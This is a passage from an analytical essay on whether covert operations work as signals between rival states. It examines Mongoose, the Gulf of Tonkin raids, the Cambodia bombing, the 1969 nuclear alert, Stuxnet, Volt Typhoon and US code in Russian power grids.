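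A rival's reaction to covert aid is easiest to attribute to the message it sent when the aid was too weak to change the war. Angola in December 1975 comes close to such a case. Colby thought nothing his committee was discussing would matter militarily, and by Kissinger's account the Soviet airlift paused that month. But Ford had just warned Dobrynin in person, and that warning could explain any Soviet hesitation. The Stinger missiles sent to Afghanistan are no easier to interpret, because they showed a greater American commitment but also shot down Soviet helicopters.

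## Why have secret signals failed or misled?

Soviet and American leaders drew fairly sensible conclusions from each other's secret aid in Angola and Afghanistan. Four American operations of the 1960s had worse results: sabotage against Cuba, raids on North Vietnam, the bombing of Cambodia and a secret nuclear alert. Historians have studied these cases partly because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often secret signals fail. They are more useful for learning whether a signal failed because the rival did not notice it, blamed someone else, missed its meaning or refused to believe it.

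### Sabotage against Cuba

In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and lost within days. President Kennedy kept trying to remove Fidel Castro, and on 30 November 1961 he ordered Operation Mongoose, a covert programme of spying, propaganda, sabotage and support for guerrillas under Edward Lansdale, an air force general. *Program review by Brigadier General Lansdale, February 20* scheduled an open revolt for the first two weeks of October 1962 and a new government by the end of that month.

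The United States did not use Mongoose to send Castro a message. In August 1961, a government task force on Cuba had decided to ignore him in public while secretly attacking economically important targets in Cuba, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2019) describes. Washington wanted Castro gone, so nothing he offered could have stopped the pressure.

Lansdale wanted to impress Cubans who might rebel. In *Review of Operation Mongoose*, Lansdale (1962) told his superiors on 25 July that potential rebels would lose hope if they decided the United States would only "watch and talk". But his orders were to keep the operation quiet, and he reported that he had done so. In March, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had worried about losing a supply plane over Cuba. According to *Notes on Special Group Meeting* by John McCone (1962), then head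 of the CIA, Kennedy thought the public reaction would probably halt every other operation if people traced the plane to the United States.

Castro's government found out about Mongoose anyway, through agents who had infiltrated the exile groups and the capture of several saboteurs. Philip Brenner and James Blight conclude in a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1995) that Havana had a reasonably accurate picture of the operation without ever seeing the plans. By May 1962 Cuban leaders expected an American invasion. They reasoned that Kennedy would not accept the defeat at the Bay of Pigs, and they saw Cuba's suspension from the Organization of American States that January as a prelude to war. Mongoose and other American military preparations reinforced a fear they already had.

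Moscow knew less about Mongoose. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received only fragmentary intelligence about it, according to Colhoun in *The Untold Origins of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy's private remarks were ambiguous. Over a meal in January 1962, he told Alexei Adzhubei, a Soviet editor and Khrushchev's son-in-law, that the United States was not planning to invade Cuba. He then said that after the Bay of Pigs he had rebuked the head of the CIA, telling him to "learn from the Russians", who had ended the 1956 uprising in Hungary in three days. Adzhubei reported both remarks to the Soviet leadership in *Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington* (1962). Soviet leaders could have believed the denial, or noticed that Kennedy seemed to regret the failure of the invasion more than the attempt.

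### Did Mongoose bring the missiles to Cuba?

On 21 May 1962 Khrushchev proposed to his colleagues that they secretly station nuclear missiles in Cuba. The minutes, *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), list the proposal under how to help Cuba "remain firm", but also record that it "will be an offensive policy". They do not mention American sabotage, but they are only a few lines long, so the omission means little.

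Two months after that meeting, Lansdale reported that no American-sponsored sabotage had yet taken place. The CIA expected to have landed 11 teams by the end of July, but it had aborted 19 missions by sea. Exiles had carried out some sabotage on their own initiative. Khrushchev therefore cannot have been reacting in May to a campaign of American sabotage. If Mongoose influenced him, it did so through intelligence about Washington's plans, through the exiles' attacks, or through what frightened Cubans told him.

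Participants in the crisis disagreed about Khrushchev's motives for decades. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Soviet and Cuban delegates insisted that the missiles were there to stop the United States from overthrowing Castro. The Americans thought this claim was meant to hide Khrushchev's wish to offset the large US lead in nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Participants Meet in Moscow*. Soviet documents released since then support parts of both accounts. *Blundering on the brink*, by Radchenko and Zubok, attributes the decision to Khrushchev's fear of an invasion and his resentment of American assertiveness in Europe. A historian interviewed by HistoryNet says Khrushchev meant to reveal the missiles in November and use them to bargain over Berlin, Laos and a ban on nuclear tests.

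Fear for Cuba was probably one of several reasons Khrushchev sent the missiles, but the Bay of Pigs had done more than Mongoose to create that fear. He might well have sent them even if Mongoose had never existed.

Havana also had reason to fear an invasion. Under the guidelines for Mongoose, planners were to stop short of creating a need for American armed intervention but keep preparing for one. A planning paper in the State Department's published records specifies that an invasion should be fast and strong enough to leave the Communist countries little chance to respond. Cuban leaders were right that Washington wanted to overthrow them. As far as the American records show, they mistook a contingency plan for a decision to invade, though the two were hard to tell apart from Havana.

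Cuban exiles made Washington's covert signals even harder to read. On 24 August 1962 an exile student group loaded a speedboat with guns, entered Havana harbour and fired for seven minutes at a hotel where Soviet and Czech advisers lived. The CIA had been supporting the group but had not ordered the attack. Officials in Washington did not fully control the missions that followed, either. In October, during the missile crisis, a CIA team set out to attack a copper mine at Matahambre after a series of miscommunications let the postponed mission go ahead. Three more teams had left Florida before Robert Kennedy found out and demanded a halt. The president's order to stop all missions against Cuba went out on 30 October. Soviet commanders who learned of these landings during the crisis could reasonably have mistaken them for the first stage of an invasion, which the president was trying to avoid.

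### Raids on North Vietnam

At the start of 1964 President Johnson approved OPLAN 34A, a programme of covert attacks on North Vietnam using South Vietnamese crews. American officials were looking for ways to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgencies in Laos and South Vietnam. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, those who demanded more pressure that year assumed that Hanoi would give up the insurgencies if it faced a credible prospect of losing its industry to direct attack. The raids were much too small to destroy that industry, so they could coerce Hanoi only by signalling that larger attacks might follow.

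On the night of 30 July, patrol boats shelled two North Vietnamese islands that the Americans suspected were bases for infiltrating the South. Meanwhile, the destroyer USS Maddox was starting an intelligence patrol in the same waters, the Gulf of Tonkin. The patrol belonged to a separate programme. Its rules, which the State Department has published, let the ship come within 8 nautical miles of the mainland and 4 of the islands. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the Maddox about 30 miles from the coast. The ship fired back and American jets strafed the boats, according to a White House duty officer's report published by the Naval History and Heritage Command.

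Washington treated the raids on North Vietnamese islands and the naval patrols nearby as separate operations. A North Vietnamese officer who found an American warship nearby just after his islands came under fire had little reason to think the two were unrelated.

On 4 August the navy reported a second attack, and the National Security Council met. Johnson asked whether the North Vietnamese wanted a war. McCone said no, they were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their off-shore islands" and out of pride. He also called their attack "a signal to us" that they had the will to continue the war, according to the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

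If McCone was right, Hanoi had noticed the raids, knew that the United States was behind them, and responded to a show of determination with one of its own. One would expect a secret signal to fail earlier, because the target doesn't notice it or doesn't know who sent it.

His judgement deserves some weight, because he had no obvious reason to blame his own government's operation. But he gave it within hours of the reports, and nothing in the notes suggests that he had a source inside the North Vietnamese leadership. He was also explaining two reported attacks, and historians now generally agree that the second did not happen. Carl Rowan, who ran the government's information agency, asked at the meeting whether they knew "for a fact" that it had taken place, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that they would know in the morning. McCone's explanation still fits the real attack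 of 2 August, but his remark that the North Vietnamese were "raising the ante" has less support, since one attack is weaker evidence of a policy than two.

Even the real attack may reveal little about what Hanoi's leaders thought. In 1997 the director of Hanoi's Institute of Military History said that a local commander had ordered it on his own initiative, according to Historians Against the War, an American activist group. The commander may still have been responding to the raids, but then his attack shows how one officer interpreted them. The director was speaking 33 years after the attack, and his government may have preferred not to be seen as having started it.

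Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, apparently did not think the raids had conveyed the message. "We have been trying to get a signal to Hanoi and Peking," he told the council, and added that the American response to the second attack might be that signal. The response was overt air strikes on North Vietnamese bases. Hanoi's leaders presumably knew their boats had not attacked anyone on 4 August, so they could not easily have learned from the strikes that attacking American ships brings retaliation. The strikes would have looked to them more like an escalation for which Washington had invented an excuse.

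Secrecy also affected the American side of the exchange. At the same meeting Rusk called the attack "unprovoked", a word also used in the draft resolution he wanted Congress to consider, although McCone attributed the attack to American raids. Members of Congress who did not know about the raids could not weigh that explanation when they authorised Johnson to use force a few days later. The raids had helped to provoke a public clash, and keeping them secret then made it harder to argue for restraint.

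### The bombing of Cambodia

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 wanting concessions from North Vietnam at the peace talks in Paris. Documents published in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002) show that within weeks officials were discussing "potential military actions" that might jar Hanoi into making concessions. The military chiefs' options included pretending to prepare for nuclear escalation. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked for something with a lower profile because he feared turbulence at home and abroad.

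On 2 March his assistant, Alexander Haig, sent him an outline of ways to signal an intention to escalate if the other side stayed stubborn in Paris. The list included bombing enemy positions in Cambodia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. The bombing began on 17 March. The outline supports Carson and Yarhi-Milo's view that Nixon meant the bombing partly as a message, and it is better evidence than a later explanation because it was written beforehand.

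Hanoi was supposed to conclude that Nixon would expand the war into places earlier presidents had left alone. The message to Moscow is harder to document. Around the same time, Nixon told French President Charles de Gaulle that the Soviet Union supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there. He probably hoped that Soviet leaders would see a widening war and press Hanoi to settle.

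Hanoi could easily tell that the United States was bombing Cambodia, since no other country in the war had heavy bombers there. Yet North Vietnam did not publicly protest. Its silence does not necessarily mean that the message had got through and that Hanoi was tacitly cooperating, as Washington had over the Soviet pilots in Korea.

A simpler explanation for the silence is that North Vietnam did not admit to having troops in neutral Cambodia, so it could hardly complain that the Americans were bombing them. It would have kept quiet whether the bombing frightened its leaders, angered them or seemed to them an ordinary attack on their bases. If, for illustration, Hanoi would stay silent 90 percent of the time whether it was intimidated or defiant, an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would still think so after hearing nothing.

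North Vietnam's conduct is better evidence of the bombing's effect than its silence is. The talks in Paris remained deadlocked, and by the summer Nixon was considering a nuclear alert, which he would hardly have needed if the bombing had worked. But the deadlock does not show whether Hanoi understood the threat and defied it or saw only an attempt to destroy its bases, which were a real military target.

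Secrecy also weakened whatever threat there was. Kissinger had asked for quieter measures because he worried about the reaction at home, and most Americans did not learn the full extent of the bombing until 1973. If Hanoi's leaders guessed why Nixon was hiding it, they had reason to think American opinion would stop him from going much further.

### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Nixon next tried verbal warnings. In August 1969 he told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had his own contacts in Hanoi, "I don't make idle threats." On 27 September he made a prearranged call to Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kissinger was to tell Dobrynin that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

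Two weeks later, the United States quietly raised the readiness of its nuclear forces around the world. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), Sagan and Suri interpret the alert as a test of Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that rivals would make concessions to a president who seemed capable of anything. In their view, Nixon wanted Soviet leaders to fear that he might do whatever it took to end the war, and to put pressure on Hanoi.

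The alert was a secret military signal, not a covert action in the strict sense, because it did not change conditions in another country and the bombers and ships were plainly American. It is still a useful test of private signalling. It had no physical effect on the Soviet Union, so if Soviet leaders had reacted, they would have been reacting to what the alert meant.

In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff instructed Strategic Air Command that its measures should be "discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening". From 13 October the command stopped training flights and put more bombers on ground alert. Elsewhere, commanders imposed radio silence, sent ships into the Gulf of Aden, watched Soviet vessels bound for North Vietnam more closely and kept as many missile submarines at sea as they could. Late on 26 October, bombers carrying nuclear weapons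 began to fly an orbit over eastern Alaska. The alert ended on 30 October, and the public did not hear about it until the 1980s.

Nixon wanted Moscow to believe that he was dangerous, but his officers had orders to choose steps that would not look dangerous. A government testing its procedures would also raise readiness in a careful, limited way, and the Pentagon called Nixon's measures a readiness test.

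The officers could not have made the message clearer, because nobody had told them what it was. On 6 November General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to the defence secretary that the operation's success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown". The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes this letter and the State Department historians who later read the full classified record and found "no definitive explanation".

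Those historians describe two theories. In one, Nixon was trying to frighten Moscow into helping over Vietnam. In the other, he wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, which was then in a border conflict with the Soviet Union. American intelligence had reported that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and Kissinger later wrote that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" over those threats.

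The evidence better supports the Vietnam theory. On 17 October Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. Haldeman wrote this during the alert, whereas Kissinger made his remark about China years later and did not mention an alert. But even historians with access to the American files cannot be sure what the alert meant, and Soviet analysts counting bombers had a much harder task. The border conflict gave them an obvious alternative explanation to Vietnam.

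### Did Moscow understand the alert?

Soviet forces noticed at least part of the alert. On 22 October Wheeler reported that the Soviet navy had seen the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended continuing the exercise there. Yet on 27 October the CIA found "no reflection of acute concern by the Soviets", and no mention of it in Soviet media or diplomacy.

When Dobrynin asked for a meeting with Nixon, Kissinger told Haldeman that this might be the "big break" on Vietnam. But an ambassador can ask for a meeting for many reasons. Officials who have sent a secret signal are eager for signs that it arrived, and they can easily mistake an ordinary diplomatic request for one.

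Soviet leaders may have understood the alert and chosen to ignore it, which would have been a sensible response to a bluff. American records would look the same whether they ignored the alert or failed to understand it. Records of Soviet deliberations could show which happened. Without them, there is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow connected the bombers to Vietnam. Soviet policy did not change, which suggests that nobody there was very alarmed.

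The alert also created risks that did not strengthen its message. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons can crash. Planners ruled out extra spy flights near Soviet territory because of the danger of incidents, but they could not control everything the commands did. Sagan and Suri found that commanders resisted some of the president's orders, ignored others and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked. Soviet observers therefore saw activity that reflected both Nixon's intentions and the habits of individual commands. They might also have taken the alert as American support for China when war between the Soviet Union and China seemed possible. Sagan and Suri judge that the alert was both ineffective and dangerous.

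Soviet leaders could not see many of the dangers in October 1969, and Nixon did not know about some of them, so these dangers could have caused a disaster without making the threat any more believable.

### Misunderstood, or understood and defied?

| Operation | Did the rival notice? | Did it know who was responsible? | What did it apparently understand? | How did it respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
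| Mongoose | Yes in Havana; partly in Moscow | Yes, though not always on whose orders | That an invasion was coming | Sought and accepted protection |
| OPLAN 34A | Yes | Yes, in McCone's judgement | Hostile pressure | Fought back, perhaps on a local commander's orders |
| Cambodia | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Made no concession |
| October 1969 alert | Partly | Yes | Nothing that the records show | Carried on as before |

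Secrecy did surprisingly little to hide the sender in these four cases. In Cuba, uncertainty about the exiles came closest to preventing attribution, but Havana still correctly identified the government behind the campaign. The problems arose later, when leaders had to decide what the acts meant and how to respond.

The alert is the best example of a signal that was misunderstood, or at least never understood. Kissinger might have fixed this by telling Dobrynin privately that American bombers were on alert because of Vietnam.

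Clearer wording would probably not have made the raids on North Vietnam succeed as a signal, because no signal of American resolve could directly change how much Hanoi wanted to win. Suppose Hanoi would have lost 20 by abandoning the insurgency in the South and 12 from the bombing it feared. If its leaders thought there was an even chance that the Americans would carry out the threat, their expected loss from continuing was 6. A perfect signal would have raised that loss to 12, which was still less than 20, so they would have carried on. These numbers are invented, but they fit what happened later, when the United States bombed North Vietnam openly for years without getting Hanoi to give up the South.

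A government that mistakes a rival's defiance for misunderstanding will repeat its message more forcefully, and each repetition will bring the two sides closer to a war that the rival has already decided to risk. If the rival has in fact misunderstood but the government thinks it is defiant, the government may carry out a threat that the rival never knew about. Officials at the time can seldom tell which problem they face, because the rival fails to comply in both cases and the evidence that would separate them is in the rival's private discussions.

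In Cuba, secret signals failed for a different reason. Castro's government was more convinced of American hostility and determination than Washington wished. But it could not make itself safe by changing its behaviour, because the United States aimed to remove it. A stronger display of American resolve would only have given Havana a better reason to accept the Soviet missiles.

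## Can cyber sabotage carry a warning?

In the failures of the 1960s, the rival usually knew who was behind the operation. Cyber sabotage can fail as a warning at an earlier stage, because it often works best when the victim does not suspect sabotage.

A government that wants to warn its rival has to give up some of this advantage. The rival must find the code or hear about it, and can then remove it.

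### What Iran learned from Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to slow Iran's nuclear programme. It reached the control computers at Natanz, an enrichment plant that Iran had cut off from the internet, and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Some of them broke while the operators' instruments showed nothing wrong.

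*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) reports that around 2008 perhaps more than 20 percent of Iran's centrifuges were failing, when engineers might have expected up to 10 percent. The Iranians could not tell whether the cause was bad parts, bad engineering or sabotage. They shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists. One participant in the operation said the failures were meant to "make them feel they were stupid". Another said the attackers spread the damage over time because sudden, wholesale destruction would not have looked like incompetence.

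Stuxnet gave Iran's leaders no evidence of resolve before 2010, because they did not know that anyone had taken the risk of launching it. By Carson and Yarhi-Milo's reasoning, it should have been good evidence, because it was expensive and could have started a war.

The attackers had programmed the worm to delete itself in 2012, but a coding error let it spread to computers outside Iran, and security experts in Belarus found it in 2010. Iran then learned that its enemies could reach Natanz and had been willing to damage it. In Jervis's terms, the discovery was an index, since the attackers had tried hard to prevent it.

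The worm's discovery also gave Iran evidence of its enemies' caution. President Bush had wanted a "third option" between bombing and doing nothing, so an Iranian official could reasonably have seen the worm as a sign that Washington was reluctant to bomb.

Since then, Iran has been quick to suspect sabotage. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, it accused Israel, whose defence minister, Benny Gantz, replied that "not every event" in Iran was Israel's doing. After a blackout there in 2021, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, promised to fill the plant with better centrifuges and said the attack would strengthen Iran in its talks with the United States. He would probably have said this in public whatever the government thought in private. But Iran did increase enrichment during the talks, so recognising the sabotage does not seem to have made it more willing to compromise.

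### Pressure without a message

Vićić and colleagues argue that sabotage can help coerce a rival even if the rival never notices it. In their mathematical model, one state demands that another abandon a project and threatens sanctions if it refuses. The second state doesn't know how likely its project is to succeed, and has to judge from a reading such as its test results. Secret sabotage makes that reading worse. Vićić and colleagues leave physical damage out of the model to isolate this effect, which they call clandestine distortion.

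If *b* is the true chance of success, the reading, *θ*, is:

*θ* = *b* without sabotage, and *θ* = *b* / (1 + *γ*) with it

Here *γ* measures how badly the sabotage distorts the reading. The target knows that some attackers are skilled enough to do this and others are not. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that it faces an unskilled one, it corrects the reading upwards:

estimated chance of success = *pθ* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *γ*)*θ*

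It continues the project if this estimate, multiplied by the value of success, is greater than the cost of sanctions.

Suppose success is worth 10 and sanctions cost 3. If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up when its chance of success was below 30 percent. Now suppose sabotage halves the reading (*γ* = 1), and the target thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that its rival is skilled. It estimates its true chance of success at 1.2 times the reading, so it gives up when the reading is below 25 percent. But if sabotage has halved the reading, a reading of 25 percent corresponds to a true chance of 50 percent. The target therefore abandons projects with a true chance of between 30 and 50 percent, which it would otherwise have continued.

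The model's formula somewhat overstates this effect because it treats the target's suspicion as constant, although a poor reading gives the target reason to suspect sabotage. If every true chance of success is equally likely beforehand, correcting for this lowers the 50 percent figure to 45 percent, so the main result still holds.

The advantage shrinks as the target becomes more suspicious. If the target is 90 percent sure that its rival is skilled, sabotage leads it to abandon projects with a true chance of success of up to about 32 percent, barely above the original 30. But stopping would make things worse for the attacker, because the target would still correct for sabotage and continue any project with a chance above about 16 percent. The attacker can end up worse off than if everyone knew it had never had the ability.

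In this form of coercion, the sabotage itself gives no warning. The sanctions communicate the demand, the threat and the promise of relief, while the sabotage makes the project seem less worthwhile. The sabotage helps only while the target is unsure that it is happening. A government that advertises its skill at sabotage to deter rivals therefore makes this kind of sabotage less useful.

Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet worked this way. Iran showed little interest in limiting its programme before 2007, but was holding secret talks with the United States by the end of the decade, and in 2015 it accepted limits in return for relief from sanctions. The timing only weakly supports their view, because most of the bargaining took place after Iran had learned that its engineers were not to blame and after sanctions had become much harsher. Vićić and colleagues reply that by then the talks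 had their own momentum.

The paper also discusses North Korea, where only one of eight early missile tests succeeded. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into possible American sabotage, and rewarded his scientists with luxury apartments instead of firing them. This is what the model predicts for a suspicious target, but experts disagree about whether the United States ever sabotaged the missiles.

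### Why cyber threats are hard to make

A government that wants its sabotage to serve as a threat faces different problems. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) assessed cyber operations against the requirements of ordinary coercion and concluded that they are mostly poor tools for it. Passchier (2020) summarises those requirements as costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance.

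Cyber sabotage is a poor way to communicate a warning because attribution takes time. If investigators need four months to identify an intruder, the crisis that prompted the intrusion may be over. Threatening harm is also difficult because the attacker's code may fail or do far less than planned. And the threat is hard to make credible, since proving that the attacker has access helps the victim shut it out.

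For example, suppose a blackout would mean a loss of 20 for a rival, and the code has a 50 percent chance of causing one. The rival's expected loss from refusing a demand is 10, so it should accept if complying means a loss of 5. But the rival has no reason to believe that the code exists. If the attacker proves it by naming the power station, and the rival has an 80 percent chance of removing the code before the deadline, the expected loss from refusing falls to 2 and the rival should refuse. A fleet does not have this weakness, because revealing it to the enemy does not disable it.

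Reassurance is no easier. Even if an intruder promises to leave, the victim cannot readily check that it has gone.

Sceptics of this argument see the loss of access as an advantage. An article on "swaggering" in War on the Rocks proposes that a state can show resolve by deliberately using up a valuable vulnerability, and that its choice of vulnerability shows how much it cares. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* interprets American leaks about operations against Iran and Russia similarly. In Fearon's terms, the lost vulnerability is a sunk cost. But the rival has to know what the vulnerability was worth, which is difficult when the sender has kept it secret. The rival must also believe that the sender has others, or the sender will have shown that it cared but also disarmed itself.

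Some cyberattacks do communicate clearly. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files, comes with a written demand and an offer to undo the damage. Vićić and colleagues also describe a 2025 working paper by Michael Joseph in which a target learns to avoid certain behaviour because attacks keep following it. The target doesn't need to know which of several enemies is responsible, but it must recognise the attacks as attacks, and they must recur often enough for it to notice the pattern.

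### Showing restraint instead

Erica Lonergan (who published the earlier article as Erica Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2022 that cyber operations may be better at conveying restraint. They call this accommodative signalling, a mixture of resolve and reassurance that gives both sides room to step back. The weaknesses of a cyber threat help here because the damage is usually limited, rarely kills anyone directly, and is less visible to the public, so the target's leaders can absorb it without having to respond.

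Erica Lonergan gives an example from 2019 in *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, written for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved an air strike, then called it off, saying a general had told him 150 people would die. The United States instead reportedly attacked a database that Iran used to target oil tankers. It did not officially claim responsibility, but unnamed officials told reporters the attack would "demonstrate strength".

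The confrontation did not grow into a war, although the cancelled air strike may have reassured Iran more than the cyberattack did. But Defense One reports that the United States launched another cyber operation that year in response to an attack on Saudi oil facilities. This fits the argument that such operations are better at containing a crisis than at deterring the next one.

In early 2024, Iranian-backed militants killed three American service members. Before the United States responded, officials told NBC News that the response would include cyber operations. Lonergan believes this was the first known American warning of its kind. The officials named no targets, so the warning did little to help Iran defend itself, but Iran would know how to interpret a sudden computer failure.

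Restraint is harder to convey when the target is a nuclear system. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo (2022), in *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*, warn that Russia could take a demonstration against its nuclear command network for the start of an attack. They also note that states are only beginning to develop shared ways of judging intentions in cyberspace. A credible demonstration would have to show a real ability to interfere with the weapons, and Russian policy since 2020 has allowed for nuclear use in response to attacks that would undermine its nuclear forces. Their warning is more striking because Yarhi-Milo is also one of the two scholars behind the argument that covert action can communicate resolve.

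Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo also find that American civilian officials tend to want cyber operations noticed. Chris Inglis, President Biden's first national cyber director, said adversaries should know they had "felt the hand of whomever". Military commanders more often talk about disrupting the enemy's operations as an end in itself. A president could therefore order an operation as a warning, and the people running it could design it to stay hidden.

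### When is a secret worth revealing?

*Conceal or Reveal?*, by Brendan Green and Austin Long, argues that whether a state should reveal a secret capability depends partly on how unique it is and how well the rival can respond. A state should hide a capability that it cannot replace and that the rival could easily counter, but it has less to lose by revealing one that it can replace and that the rival would be slow to counter.

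*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes one capability that the United States concealed and one that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems. Washington kept it secret because Moscow could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily once it knew about them. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been intercepting Soviet air defence communications. The disclosure let it show that Soviet officials were lying about the airliner. Washington had less to lose in this case because it had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

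A government can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, but apparently fed it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the same point about weapons in general, noting that a navy can show it can hit a ship at long range without handing over the missile's design.

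By these conditions, a hidden route into one power station is bad to reveal, because it may have taken years to find and the rival can close it in a day. Access to hundreds of poorly defended organisations is better to reveal, because the rival will struggle to clean all of them and the intruder can probably find others.

Green and Long's argument concerns long peacetime rivalries, in which a state has time to replace a capability it gives up. In a crisis, the state may need that capability before it can replace it.

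### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

China's access to American infrastructure was closer to the second kind. The United States says that a hacking group researchers call Volt Typhoon works for Beijing. Paganini (2025), *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, reports that the group has been active since at least mid-2021 and entered organisations in the United States and on the Pacific island of Guam, in sectors including communications, transport, utilities and government. It was hard to detect because it mostly used tools already on its victims' systems. Microsoft judged that it was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that the hackers spent 300 days inside the American electric grid.

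When American officials publicly blamed Beijing for the Volt Typhoon hacks in 2024, China denied responsibility. That April, a Chinese government agency and a security company claimed that Volt Typhoon was really a ransomware gang called Dark Power, as HITB's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* reports.

In December 2024, about a dozen American and Chinese representatives met for half a day in Geneva, in a meeting led by Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025). The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to prepare attacks on civilian infrastructure, or the extent to which Washington would regard this as an act of war. They also wanted to convey doubts that President Xi Jinping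 fully knew what the hackers were doing.

Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Nobody on the Chinese side said directly that China was responsible. A former American official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. American officials thought the purpose was to scare the United States out of joining a war over the island.

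The Americans could interpret Wang's remark because they had already found the hackers, attributed the intrusions to China and concluded that someone who breaks into a water utility is probably not looking for secrets. They treated Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese breach of American telephone companies, as closer to ordinary spying, and largely set it aside at the meeting. Wang's remark, which would have been another complaint about Taiwan if there had been no intrusions, linked them to that particular dispute. Until he made it, the intrusions could have been preparation for war and nothing else.

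The intrusions were clandestine at first, and China used them as a signal only after the United States had exposed them. By then China had little secrecy left to lose. It took a risk by hinting at responsibility just after the Americans had mentioned an act of war, but the hint was vague and private, which limited that risk.

Wang may have meant something milder, since saying that hacking "resulted from" American policy could be an excuse or a grievance. The Journal relied on unnamed American officials, and its wording implies that at least one person in the room was not convinced. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, infers from how the Chinese government usually works that an official would make such an admission only on instructions from the top. If so, Wang's remark also helped to answer the American doubts about Xi.

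Cary also thinks China wanted Washington to know that it was willing to use its access. This claim is the hardest to establish, because even a Chinese government with no firm intention of fighting over Taiwan would find it useful to be able to disrupt American ports. The access is good evidence of capability and planning, but weaker evidence of resolve.

The message did reach senior American officials, since both the Biden White House and Trump's transition team received detailed summaries. There is little sign that it made them more cautious. Trump administration officials later said they would pursue more offensive cyber operations against China, though they may have wanted to do so anyway.

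On 11 April 2025, the day after the Journal published its report, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that it distorted the facts (Global Times, *'Distortion of facts'*, 2025). The ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), calls the report "complete disinformation" and accuses American intelligence of framing China. Lin also complained of American cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure and of cyber military cooperation between the United States and Taiwan. Four days later, Chinese police accused three alleged National Security Agency agents of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*).

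The denial is weak evidence about what Wang said. Beijing would have denied a true report as readily as a false one, since a private hint is useful partly because the sender can disown it.

### American code in Russian networks

The United States has reportedly prepared similar attacks on Russia. In June 2017 the Washington Post reported that President Obama had approved a plan to place cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure after Moscow interfered in the 2016 election. The plan was in its early stages when Obama left office. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had put potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid.

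There is no good evidence that Obama's officials meant Russia to find the code. However, Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo quote Michael Daniel, Obama's cyber adviser, as saying that the aim of penalizing Russia was partly to "openly demonstrate that we could do it as a deterrent".

The 2019 disclosure looks more deliberate. National Security Council officials told the Times they had no security objection to the details it was about to publish, and the paper took this as a possible sign that Washington wanted Russia to notice some of the intrusions. John Bolton, then national security adviser, said publicly that adversaries should know the United States had authorised offensive cyber operations. Defense One describes such disclosures as "choreographed", with unnamed but probably authorised sources. Washington may well have wanted Moscow to know that the code existed but not where to look for it.

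Even a deliberate disclosure would have left Moscow unsure how far Washington would go. The code, like the Chinese access, was clearer evidence of capability than of intent. A later article in War on the Rocks asks what Russian action would lead the United States to cut off power in a nuclear-armed country whose leaders might think a first strike was coming.

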